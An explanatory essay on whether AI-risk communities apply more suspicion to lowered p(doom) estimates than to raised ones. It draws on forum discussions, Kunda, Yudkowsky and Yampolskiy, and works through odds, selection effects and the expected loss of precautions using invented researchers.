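# Suspicion of optimism in AI risk communities and its effect on their estimates

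## What the dispute is about

People who fear that artificial intelligence could end in disaster for humanity often estimate the probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Some members of the communities that study this risk complain that their colleagues look for a hidden motive when someone lowers an estimate but take a raised estimate at face value. Other members reply that this doesn't happen, or that there is good reason for it.

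Ana and Ben are invented researchers on the same team. Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 40%, then lowers it to 15% after reading a series of experiments in which safety training held up under attack. Ben starts at 15% and goes up to 40% after reading an equally large and careful series in which the training failed. A colleague asks Ana what she is avoiding but thanks Ben for his candour, and nobody looks up either set of experiments.

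Conversations like this one happen among a fairly small group of people. Many of them use LessWrong, a web forum founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. Its regulars, known as rationalists, try to reason in explicit probabilities and to catch their own biases, so a charge of self-deception is more serious there than in most places. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a neighbouring movement, whose members look for ways to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of them rank AI risk among the top priorities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, did early work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. It now argues for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, and its leading figures give some of the highest estimates of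 the probability of catastrophe. AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build those systems and also employ many of the people who study the danger. One person may post on LessWrong, work for a laboratory and have close friends at MIRI, so a remark about that person's motives can affect their job and friendships.

### What p(doom) measures

Ana and Ben are revising their p(doom), a half-joking name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. Definitions and time limits vary a good deal. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of the events people may have in mind. One is that AI kills everyone, within either five to ten years or 80 to 200 years. Another is that everyone dies shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do the intellectual work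 people do) or of superintelligence (a system far better at it than people are). Disagreement about these events depends on separate questions, such as whether today's kind of language model can lead to AGI or how hard a superintelligence would be to align. King adds that a person may report either what their own reasoning implies or an all-things-considered figure.

People can seem to change their minds when they have only stated their estimates under different conditions. Suppose Ana's 40% was her probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives this century, and she puts the chance of its arriving at 37.5%. Leaving aside catastrophes from less capable systems, her unconditional probability is 0.40 × 0.375, or 15%. She could report 40% in one conversation and 15% in the next without changing any belief.

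The word "doom" causes as much trouble as the dates. In the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one commenter complains that the term may mean an AI takeover, human extinction, extinction resulting from a takeover, or the loss of all value in the future, and expects their probabilities to differ considerably. The hardest cases to classify are futures in which people survive but are not in charge. According to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, many longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) would count a permanent AGI takeover as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly. A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, grants that many people would plausibly not call even a severe and permanent loss of power "doom", though it fits the philosopher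 Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

A reply to King's post gives an example of two people who largely agree but report very different estimates. Alice announces a p(doom) of 90% and Bob one of 5%. Both think humanity will very likely lose control of its future to AI, and neither is much worried that AI will kill everyone. Their estimates differ because Alice counts the loss of control as doom and Bob does not. Conversely, two people who both say 20% may be thinking of different events and mistakenly conclude that they agree.

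We therefore have to assume that Ana and Ben mean the same event, over the same period and under the same conditions. With real people, an onlooker would need to ask whether this is so before treating a change in the number as a revision.

### Motives and temperaments

The colleague who asks Ana what she is avoiding suspects her of motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it, by searching for or weighing evidence unevenly. Much of the idea's modern form comes from Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of experiments in social psychology. Kunda distinguishes wanting an accurate answer from wanting a particular one. People who want a particular answer still try to be rational. They search their memories for support, build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and fail to notice that they have consulted only part of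 what they know. A student who wants to believe she will do well academically may recall more of her successes than her failures. But she will not reach that conclusion if she cannot find enough evidence for it, and people often accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong.

Ana's colleague suspects that she stopped looking once she had found her experiments, and therefore need not think that she invented or misread them. Ben could have done the same, since for Kunda any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning may act as a motive, whether or not the preferred conclusion is pleasant.

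It is hard to establish whether motivated reasoning has occurred in a given case, even in a laboratory. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s could explain all the supposed demonstrations without any motive, since people may have drawn flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, reserve the term for cases where the wish for a particular answer dominates the wish to be right. Even so, they list as an open question how to tell whether a measured bias comes from motivated reasoning or from something else. They point out that recognising a biased judgment requires some idea of what an unbiased one would look like. Ana's colleague has much less to work with than a psychologist does, knowing only two numbers and a direction.

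The word "optimist" also causes confusion. In this dispute, an optimist is someone with a low p(doom) and a pessimist is someone with a high one. In ordinary speech, the words describe temperament, and a cheerful person may still think catastrophe is likely. Forum arguments often switch between the two meanings.

They did so in December 2023, after the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had launched an initiative called AI Optimism and argued that AI would be easy to control. In *The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)*, the novelist Karl von Wendt (2023) responded to their stance without addressing their arguments. He defined optimism as a tendency to give good outcomes more weight than their expected value warrants and bad outcomes less, which makes every optimist biased by definition. He argued that this tendency does little harm in someone who writes a fourth novel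 after publishers have rejected the first three, as he had done, but a great deal in people deciding whether to race towards AGI. A commenter, titotal, objected that Belrose and Pope simply believed that AI would turn out well, in the way one might be optimistic about a relationship. Titotal also called von Wendt's request for caveats selective, and asked whether he would request the same of "doomers", who in titotal's view were also biased.

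Von Wendt conceded in his answer that some doomers are biased towards bad outcomes and that he might be one of them, but he thought this bias did more good than harm for AI safety. His argument about prudence may be sound, but it gives no reason to think the resulting estimates are accurate. A person can take great precautions against a 15% risk without first persuading themselves that it is 40%. Von Wendt also describes himself as a lifelong optimist, yet he is alarmed about AI, which shows how little temperament determines a person's view of the risk.

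### Odds, log odds and likelihood ratios

Odds are a better scale than percentage points for comparing Ana's revision with Ben's. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). Ana's 40% corresponds to odds of 0.40/0.60, about 0.667, and her 15% to odds of 0.15/0.85, about 0.176.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form:

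new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, the claim here being that AI will cause a catastrophe. Ana's odds of catastrophe fell from 0.667 to 0.176, a factor of about 3.8. For that revision to be correct, the results of the experiments she read must be about 3.8 times more probable if no catastrophe is coming than if one is. Ben's odds rose by the same factor, so for his revision to be correct, the results he read must have a likelihood ratio of about 3.8 in favour of catastrophe.

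Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. On the natural-log scale, Ana goes from about −0.405 to −1.735, a fall of 1.33, and Ben rises by 1.33. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so two findings worth 0.665 each would have moved Ben as far as one worth 1.33. A reader who learned of both sets of experiments, judged them independent and gave each its full weight would end up back at their starting estimate, whatever it was. If they gave Ben's set full weight and Ana's only part of it, they would end up with a higher estimate than they started with.

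Percentage points can badly misrepresent how much evidence a change in an estimate requires. Lowering the estimated probability of catastrophe from 26% to 1% is a fall of 25 points, but it would take evidence about 35 times more likely to appear if no catastrophe is coming than if one is.

Few people calculate their p(doom) this way. A commenter in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he does not force his mind to think in log odds, and another commenter regards the number as only a summary of somebody's thoughts. The arithmetic is still a useful check because it shows how strong Ana's evidence would have to be, and one can then examine whether it is that strong.

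### Three claims that can fail separately

If Ana were to complain about her treatment, and to say that her field had become too gloomy as a result, she would be making three claims:

1. Downward revisions meet more suspicion than upward ones.
2. The difference is not justified by how often each kind of revision is mistaken.
3. The result is a group estimate that is too high.

Anecdotes cannot settle whether suspicion is unequal. That would require comparing how people respond to upward and downward revisions backed by evidence of similar quality, and participants' impressions conflict. King writes that many people use a high p(doom) as a signal of belonging, though he labels his whole post speculation. A commenter in the Yudkowsky discussion says that people at each end of the range often think it correct to ignore those at the other. If so, Ana is under suspicion mostly because of the group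 she is in, and in a different group Ben would be the one under suspicion. If the colleague only asks to see the experiments, that is ordinary criticism. Suspicion is unequal when people presume a motive behind revisions in one direction but not the other.

Even a clear difference in treatment might be reasonable. Auditors tend to look harder for overstated profits than for understated ones because managers more often have reason to overstate, and this isn't regarded as prejudice against good news. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 30% of downward revisions were mistaken but only 10% of upward ones. Ana's colleague would then have some grounds for checking her work first, but not for accepting Ben's unchecked, since one in ten upward revisions would still be mistaken. The colleague would also have no grounds for questioning Ana's state of mind without first examining the experiments.

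The last claim needs the most support. Suspicion may hurt without changing anyone's estimate, since Ana can keep her 15% and her colleagues can quietly take it into account. Other pressures may cancel the effect, for instance if people with very high estimates keep them to themselves. If a group's estimates started far too low, an upward drift could also bring them nearer the truth. And scrutiny sometimes improves judgment. Kunda reviews experiments in which people showed less of several common biases when they expected to justify their judgments to others, though in some of those studies the biases shrank only if people expected this before they saw the evidence. Questioning Ana after she has read the evidence comes too late for this benefit. But if she knew in advance that colleagues would question a lower estimate, and Ben knew that they would thank him for a higher one, she may have read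 her experiments more carefully than he read his.

People who defend the suspicion deny the second claim. They argue that nearly everyone wants AI to turn out well, so a comforting conclusion needs extra checking. Their critics answer that people can also have motives for believing alarming things, so Ana's revision is no more likely to be motivated than Ben's. Others think both camps misjudge the social pressure on people who work on AI, which they believe is stronger towards understating fears than overstating them.

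## The case for suspecting comforting revisions

Defenders of the colleague's suspicion point to other motives for optimism besides the wish to survive. AI companies earn money from products that a high estimate would call into question, and people who conclude that things will be all right can stop thinking about an unpleasant subject. On this view, the colleague needn't know anything to Ana's discredit, because the fact that she revised her estimate in the direction most people would want is reason enough to check her work again. Ben revised his against his wishes, so presumably the evidence forced him to.

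This view owes a good deal to Yudkowsky's writing on rationality. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) observes that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world. Even greedy corporations and reckless scientists need a world to pursue their aims in, so he suggests that anyone who does destroy it will probably do so by mistake. If he is right, the people who cause an AI catastrophe will have sincerely believed that their system was safe enough. Their wishful thinking would then help cause the disaster, which isn't true of wishful thinking about earthquakes.

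Basing the suspicion on people's wish to survive is awkward, though, because that wish also gives them a reason to want the truth. A sailor who badly wants to get home has a motive to believe the weather will hold, but also a motive to check the barometer. Defenders of the suspicion can reply that most people have no influence over AI, so an accurate estimate does them little practical good, while a comforting one makes them feel better now. Experiments would have to determine how much such wishes distort people's beliefs.

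### Where a search stops

In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond. The arguer then fills the space above with facts that favour B, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds, and leaves out everything that favours A. A second person lists all the signs on both boxes, works out what they imply, and only then writes down an 85% probability for box B. This person would have written a different number if the signs had been different, but the arguer would have written the same conclusion anyway, so a reader can learn from it only which owner paid more.

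Ana's colleague could also ask whether Ana would have written a number higher than 15% if the safety training had failed in the experiments she read. If she would have found another reason to write 15%, her revision is no evidence about AI. Her colleague can't tell whether this is the case from the direction of the revision.

A month later, in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, Yudkowsky argued that a hidden motive can influence when people stop looking for evidence, just as it can influence how they weigh it. Someone buying a house, for example, has to decide at some point that they have seen enough houses. Drawing on Thomas Gilovich, he wrote that people ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a welcome conclusion, but ask whether it compels them to believe an unwelcome one. He advised suspecting motivated stopping when someone ends a search at a comfortable conclusion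 while plenty of "fast cheap evidence" remains.

This is the most useful form of the case against Ana, because her colleague can check whether she looked for comparable experiments in which the training failed and read the published criticisms of the experiments she relied on. If she skipped this work, which would have taken an afternoon, her colleague has a specific complaint. Otherwise, most of the reason for suspicion is gone.

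Yudkowsky pairs this fault with its opposite, motivated continuation, in which people keep asking for more evidence to avoid a conclusion they dislike. His example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Fisher smoked and consulted for tobacco firms, which may have given him a hidden motive for calling the evidence insufficient. A research group could commit the same fault by responding to each reassuring result with a request for a slower and more expensive study. Yudkowsky's test therefore depends on which conclusion a person finds comfortable, and the colleague has to assume that Ana is more comfortable with the lower number.

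The essays are also mainly advice about one's own thinking. *The Bottom Line* closes by warning readers not to use it as an all-purpose reply to unwelcome conclusions. Yudkowsky remarks that if a clever arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. Forum users have nevertheless applied the idea to other people. One answer in the discussion *How do you identify motivated cognition in other people?* treats opposition to quick, easy tests as strong evidence of motivated stopping, and enthusiasm only for difficult or currently impossible tests as moderate evidence of motivated continuation. These signs concern how a person responds to tests and alternatives, and Ana's colleague hasn't observed those responses.

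### Hope in "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing, partly as a joke, MIRI's new strategy of "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that survival was effectively unattainable. He suggested that people who found this paralysing try to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. On that scale, raising the probability of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from 10% to 18%.

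Much of the post is an argument with imaginary questioners. One has a clever scheme for saving the world but knows of strong arguments that it will almost certainly fail. He asks whether he should act as though it will work, since everyone dies if it doesn't. Yudkowsky says no, because he thinks the questioner has escaped from an uncomfortable world into a more pleasant one. He also thinks people who do this once keep doing it, assuming away each new piece of bad news. If someone makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, a plan that needs all three has at most a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of working.

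The paraphrase *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes three options for someone who cares about survival but sees no good way to achieve it. They can try to change their psychology, which is hard. They can change their beliefs by deciding that something they do will make survival likely, which the paraphrase calls "hope". Or they can change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposes, from survival to better odds of survival. The objection to "hope" is that beliefs depend on one another, so a false belief adopted for encouragement will lead to other false beliefs and then to bad decisions.

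Yudkowsky goes further and recommends heavily discounting promising plans. He writes that a plan that looks to him as if it should definitely work has perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and one that appears to have a 40% chance has none. He compares alignment to rocket prototyping and computer security, where surprises usually make things harder. This is a better reason to distrust good news than people's wish to live, because it would apply even to someone who didn't care about the outcome. But it is a factual claim about how often plans do worse than expected, and Yudkowsky supports it with analogies rather than a count of plans. Even if he is right, someone whose p(doom) already includes this discount would be applying it twice if they also discounted Ana's experiments.

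A colleague at MIRI later explained the post in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of the institute's leaders, endorsed. The colleague described the framing as a suggestion to others who shared Yudkowsky's pessimism, made "for the sake of guarding against self-deception and motivated reasoning". The colleague also denied that MIRI had committed itself to pessimism and would refuse to become more hopeful if the situation improved. Soares had become more hopeful once, after a conference in Puerto Rico where he was impressed by how cooperative and well informed some important people seemed. He then gave humanity a double-digit percentage chance of survival, but lowered it again when the political situation worsened and he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. Defenders of the suspicion have in mind comforting revisions like this one, which Soares came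 to regret, though it is only a single case.

In the same exchange, the colleague who had explained the post as a defence against self-deception objected to what looked like a proposal to hold high estimates to a stricter standard than low ones. The colleague wrote that an ideal reasoner would by default examine optimists and pessimists with equal care.

The questioner with the clever scheme already has good reason to think his plan will fail and wants permission to ignore that reason. Ana, by contrast, says she has found evidence that the danger is smaller. If the evidence is good, accepting it doesn't mean she is avoiding the truth.

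Someone can sound hopeful and still face the facts. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted for the sake of argument that the odds were terrible but disliked the mood of Yudkowsky's post. He borrowed an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game and plans for drawing one of them. Such a player has hope but no illusions about the odds. In the comments, Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Another commenter agreed with Yudkowsky's main point, that people who face doom tend to reason in a "slippery" way and settle for plans that feel vaguely good.

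### The sceptic's motives

The money to be made from AI is a more concrete reason for suspicion than a general wish to live. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, examines why people doubt the danger and how to reduce that doubt. He says some doubters haven't read the literature or know only weak versions of the arguments, while others are experts in building AI who mistake this for expertise in making it safe. He gives most space to conflicts of interest. A researcher whose career, funding and stock options depend on AI being developed without obstruction will find it very hard to accept that the product may be unsafe. Tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were harmless, and oil companies rejected concerns about the climate despite knowing better. Yampolskiy also attributes doubt to optimism bias, the tendency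 to think oneself less at risk than others, and cites risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that machines able to outperform people threaten human self-worth.

The financial argument is sound within limits. If Ana works for an AI laboratory and owns shares in it, a careful reader will want somebody without shares to check her conclusion, just as they would want independent trials of a new drug. But her shares are the reason for the check, so it would be equally appropriate if she had kept her estimate at 15%. If Ana has no such stake, the argument doesn't apply to her.

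The comparison with tobacco is weaker. People could check the tobacco companies' assurances against rates of disease among smokers, and the companies' motives help explain claims that the evidence had already shown to be false. Yampolskiy concedes that AI is different, because superintelligent systems don't exist and nobody can test them. He therefore thinks it reasonable to call people who doubt the risk from such systems sceptics, and he keeps "denial" for those who dismiss the risks of existing systems. The sceptics' motives can't substitute for independent evidence that they are wrong.

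Yampolskiy also relies on agreement among experts when it suits his case. He defines denial as contradicting the scientific consensus on AI risk, by which he largely means the consensus of the AI safety community. Yet when opponents point out that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that people don't get to vote on the truth. His opponents could say the same about AI safety researchers. To his credit, he discloses that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished, and he suggests that juries of scientists from other disciplines assess the evidence, which would include both Ana's experiments and Ben's.

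### Does study make people more pessimistic?

Yampolskiy thinks education is the remedy for scepticism, since it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who works full-time on alignment goes further, saying that people become more pessimistic the more seriously they think about the question. The commenter says their estimates level off at different points, but almost always far above a 10% chance of disaster. If this is true, low estimates come mostly from people who stopped thinking about the question early, and it makes sense to ask Ana how much she has read.

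The commenter argued that the pattern was a sign of learning, because time spent on a task is the best predictor of success at it and bias has less influence as a person takes in more arguments and evidence. The commenter added that if the fears were mistaken, many specialists should have been abandoning them by now. The commenter, a self-described optimist, would be overjoyed to get down to 10%. When challenged, the commenter had no study to cite, only an impression from many individual opinions and surveys, and granted that people who find advanced AI intuitively dangerous are more likely to enter the field.

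Another participant replied that this selection effect could be much larger than the commenter allowed. People who read the arguments and find them weak have little reason to make a career of the subject or publicise their views, so nobody knows how many there are. The participant expected a similar pattern in biosecurity, climate change, national defence and many other fields, because people tend to stay in a field if they think its problem is serious.

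An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 100 people begin to study AI risk, half with a p(doom) of 10% and half with 40%, for an average of 25%. None of them changes their mind. Over five years, 40 of the less worried people leave for other work, but only 10 of the more worried do. The remaining 50 people have an average p(doom) of 34%. An observer who compared the beginners with the veterans would see a rise of nine percentage points and might well conclude that studying AI risk had caused it.

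The participants in that exchange relied partly on what they knew of people in the field. One named the UK's AI Security Institute among the organisations that take practical risks seriously without putting much probability on human extinction, and another replied that people they knew there put it well above 10%. The commenter who made the original claim reported becoming steadily more pessimistic through full-time work on alignment. A superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) reported moving towards the rationalists' view, though remaining far below 50%. Changes within one person are the right kind of evidence, since selection alone can't produce them. But people choose whether to mention such changes in public, and those who became calmer and moved on to another subject were probably not reading the thread.

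A survey that compares newcomers with veterans can't show whether study makes people more pessimistic or optimists are more likely to leave, because either would make the veterans gloomier. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to record people's estimates before they begin, then ask everyone, including those who leave, about the same event and period again each year. If study causes the pessimism, individuals' estimates will rise, among leavers as well as stayers. If selection causes it, individuals' estimates will stay roughly the same, and the leavers will have started lower. Both could contribute, and these records would show how much each does.

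Even if individuals' risk estimates rise as they read more, the cause could be the people they spend time with. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign people outside the field to do the reading or to read nothing, then compare the groups. The reading list would have to include the strongest arguments on each side, because someone who reads only the best case for AI risk may well be persuaded whether or not it is correct.

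### False comfort and false alarm

Some defenders of the suspicion argue that false comfort does more damage than false alarm, rather than that comforting revisions are wrong more often. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (2024) that excessive optimism may lead decision-makers to press on recklessly with unsafe technology, whereas the extra caution from excessive pessimism is less obviously catastrophic. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post, notes that people who overestimate a technology's risks may forgo its benefits, but that this did not appear to be holding back AI. Yampolskiy appeals to a version of the precautionary principle that calls for protective measures even when the harm is unlikely.

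That last clause gives away what kind of argument this is. Like von Wendt's case for prudence, it concerns what people should do and leaves their estimates alone. A small calculation shows why. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes precautions, L the loss it would cause, and C the cost of a precaution that would certainly prevent it. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L, and the precaution costs C whatever happens. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

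p × L > C, or p > C/L.

If a catastrophe would destroy 100 units of value and the precaution would use up 5, people should take the precaution whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. If the catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.5%. A larger loss lowers the threshold for acting but doesn't change the probability of the catastrophe, which depends on the evidence. Ana, who puts that probability at 15%, and Ben, who puts it at 40%, should both take the precaution.

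Exaggerating p, the probability of catastrophe, does harm when people have to choose between precautions. Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, a testing programme costs 5 and halves the risk, and a halt to development costs 20 and removes it. The expected loss, including the cost of the precaution, is 100p with no precaution, 5 + 50p with testing, and 20 with a halt.

| Choice | At p = 15% | At p = 40% |
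|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 | 40 |
| Testing programme | 12.5 | 25 |
| Halt | 20 | 20 |

The testing programme is the best option if p is 15%, but the halt is best if p is 40%. If the evidence supports 15% but a group adopts 40% to be safe, it will choose the halt and incur an expected loss of 20 instead of 12.5. The calculation already includes the severity of the catastrophe as the 100 units, so a group that raises p because of that severity is counting it twice. Häggström, who takes the danger from AI very seriously, also says that deliberately introducing a bias in either direction sounds bad to him.

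If one mistake would do more harm than another, that can still be a reason to check one person's work more thoroughly, provided the checker accepts the result either way. But the more harmful mistake isn't always the one that defenders of the suspicion expect. With the figures in the table, acting on 15% when the evidence supports 40% adds 5 units of loss, while acting on 40% when the evidence supports 15% adds 7.5, so Ben's revision deserves the closer look. If the loss from the catastrophe were 1,000 units instead, the halt would be the best choice at either estimate, and neither mistake would change the decision. With other figures, Ana's mistake would be the worse one. The group therefore has to know which decision depends on the estimate before it can say whose revision to check first.

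The argument from unequal harms also assumes that false alarm leads to caution, and Häggström gives reasons to doubt this. Pessimism can make researchers and the public give up. He is more worried about pessimism over cooperation, the belief that companies and countries will never agree not to build a dangerous system. Each participant in a race has less reason to hold back if it expects the others to carry on, so this belief can be partly self-fulfilling. Häggström sees this danger in a 2024 report by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who was hopeful about solving alignment but thought the Chinese Communist Party would never hold back unless a clearly superior United States forced it to. Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States race towards AGI as fast as it could.

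## The case that alarming beliefs can be motivated too

Critics of the double standard argue that someone in Ben's position may have a lot to gain from a higher estimate, contrary to what the case for questioning Ana's motives assumes. Ben wants to survive as much as anyone does, but he also has friends who share his fears, a job that exists because of those fears, and several public predictions on record. If the danger turned out to be small, he would be relieved, but explaining his earlier predictions would be awkward.

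### What a pessimist stands to lose

A LessWrong commenter who worries about AI and reports years of research on cognitive biases says that alarming beliefs can be motivated by loyalty to the group and by the wish to be proved right after taking a position. People whose friends have organised their lives around a danger may lose some of those friends if they stop believing in it. And someone who has told an audience that AI will probably kill them can't revise that estimate without the audience noticing. The commenter still thinks the pull towards optimism is stronger on average. Most people who fear AI are fond of technology and expect a well-behaved AGI to cure diseases, and the commenter feels a strong temptation to overrate the arguments that AGI will be safe in order to support building it.

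Career incentives may also motivate alarming beliefs. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team, the median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3.9%. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of these figures, one participant attributed the gap to a "giant financial and status incentive" for AI safety workers to exaggerate, since their jobs and standing depend on the risk being high. Another was baffled by this explanation, because someone who wanted to be rich and famous could find many better careers than AI safety.

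Both may be right. People can enter a badly paid field because they believe in the cause, then come to depend on it for their income and reputation. Their original choice shows that they weren't after money, but not how easily they could change their minds ten years later. The incentive also may not explain the gap. A third participant thought the study had recruited AI experts in general, many of whom had no safety job to protect, but later became less sure of this.

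Funding can push forecasts towards alarm even if no forecaster changes their mind. Three researchers left Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Chris Leong argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that forecasting organisations needed to hire more carefully, and expected the departures to make it harder for Epoch to raise money from funders who worry about existential risk. One participant objected that an institute which hired only people committed to short timelines and high risk would produce forecasts that repeated those views. Leong denied proposing this and wanted forecasters with varied opinions, provided they didn't use what they learned to speed up AI. But a cautious employer might find it simplest not to hire optimists.

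The fear of looking foolish is harder to see from outside. Violet Hour, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum under that name, once estimated the chance that AI powerful enough to transform society would lead to human extinction, using three probabilities: 98% that people would build superhuman AI with goals of its own, 7% that achieving those goals would mean human extinction, and 83% that the AI would be able to achieve them. Multiplied together, these come to about 6%. Violet Hour warned readers not to take the figures seriously, and wondered how much of the 83% came from wanting to avoid the hubris of calling such an AI harmless and then being killed by it. So even someone with a low p(doom) may raise part of an estimate to avoid a humiliating mistake.

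Some critics use motives of this kind to explain why well-informed people are afraid. According to *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, there are "incentives for doomsaying". *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the fears to a general foreboding about the future and motivated reasoning. Both start from the view that the fears are unreasonable and use motives to explain how clever people came to hold them, so the explanation can't help an undecided reader judge whether the fears are reasonable.

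### "I would love to be wrong"

People who report a high p(doom) often add that they would be glad to be wrong. Von Wendt did this in an exchange with Belrose about the dangers of optimism. Belrose had said that AI safety experts were a self-selected and therefore pessimistic group, and that she was at least as well placed to judge the matter as they were. She also said she had a fairly good explanation of why many people were too pessimistic and would set it out in later posts. Von Wendt granted that she might be right about the self-selection. He hoped that she and Pope were right and he was wrong, but said this didn't make him sleep any better.

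Belrose's explanation, like Yampolskiy's account of the sceptics' motives, is needed only if the people it describes are mistaken. If von Wendt's hope is sincere and he would welcome being wrong, it also seems odd to suspect him of wanting to be right.

Violet Hour answers this by distinguishing two discoveries a pessimist might hope to make. In both, the disaster won't happen, but in the first the forecast was reasonable when they made it, and in the second it was unreasonable even then. Nearly everyone would welcome the first discovery. Violet Hour doubts that everyone would welcome the second, because admitting to a false belief is easier than admitting to a faulty way of forming beliefs, particularly for people who pride themselves on careful thought. Good news may also imply that their projects were less worthwhile than they supposed, that their community achieves less, or that their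 framework was mistaken.

Suppose Ben receives good news in one of two forms. In the first, a laboratory invents a training method that withstands every known attack, so the failures he read about no longer matter. His 40% estimate was sensible given the evidence he had, and he can celebrate. In the second, a student discovers that the experimenters counted many successes as failures, which anyone who opened the data would have noticed. The future looks safer by the same amount in both cases, but in the second Ben learns that he alarmed his friends, and perhaps persuaded one of them to change career, with flawed results he never checked. Even if he sincerely wants a safe future, he may ask the student for a replication, and then for a larger one. Yudkowsky called this motivated continuation.

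When Ben says he would love to be wrong, he is telling the truth about the outcome he wants. But the student's discovery also affects his record as a thinker, so his colleague learns little from the remark about how he will treat it. She would learn more by watching whether he demands stronger proof of the scoring error than he demanded of the original experiments.

One reply to Violet Hour went further and suggested that people whose identity, reputation or career depends on a pessimistic belief may consciously prefer the good outcome while their emotions clearly favour the bad one. Violet Hour claims only that we shouldn't expect someone who reached a pessimistic conclusion by bad reasoning to welcome every optimistic correction. This doesn't imply that pessimists generally reason worse than optimists, and Violet Hour says there are obviously plenty of incentives to believe rosier conclusions.

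The argument applies equally to optimists. A researcher who had publicly promised that AI was safe would also find it painful to learn that the promise rested on careless reasoning. So the motive Violet Hour describes would lead people to keep whatever position they have already taken, and it would keep a group's estimates too high only if many members had committed to high estimates for poor reasons.

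It also changes how Ana's revision looks. To come down from 40% to 15%, she had to accept that her earlier estimate was well off. If she had defended that estimate in public or chosen her job because of it, she revised it despite a strong motive to keep it. Ben faced the same discomfort when he raised his estimate from 15%. The colleague who thanked him for his candour in accepting something unwelcome could have thanked Ana for the same reason.

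### Many arguments for one conclusion

Some critics find the arguments for catastrophe suspicious because there are so many different ones. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for a critic to answer. They were replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't accuse anyone of motivated reasoning in the essay, but a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum attributes that suspicion to Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil. By this account, they think that people who reach the same conclusion by many different routes probably started from it. Erdil contrasts them with economists, who mostly give the same few reasons for thinking tariffs are harmful.

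People could certainly give several different arguments for a belief they hold for motivated reasons. The clever arguer in Yudkowsky's story would mention the shape of box B if the blue stamp didn't persuade people. Members of a group who agreed mainly out of loyalty would each need a reason to give when asked, and they might well choose different ones.

However, a real danger can have several independent causes. An old bridge may be unsafe because of rust, floods and heavier lorries, and three inspectors might each report a different one. Several unlikely causes can also add up to a considerable risk. If there were five independent routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

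The writer who reported the suspicion didn't share it, pointing out that economists have vast amounts of data on tariffs, while AI safety is a young field trying to predict something new. A decade ago, many researchers expected human-level AI fairly soon but disagreed about which technique would produce it. People who doubt the danger also disagree among themselves. Some think alignment will be easy, and others think it may be hard but that people will be able to control badly aligned systems. If this kind of disagreement were a sign of motivated reasoning, it would count against them too. The writer still became warier of very high estimates, which seems sensible when experts disagree so much about how the catastrophe would happen.

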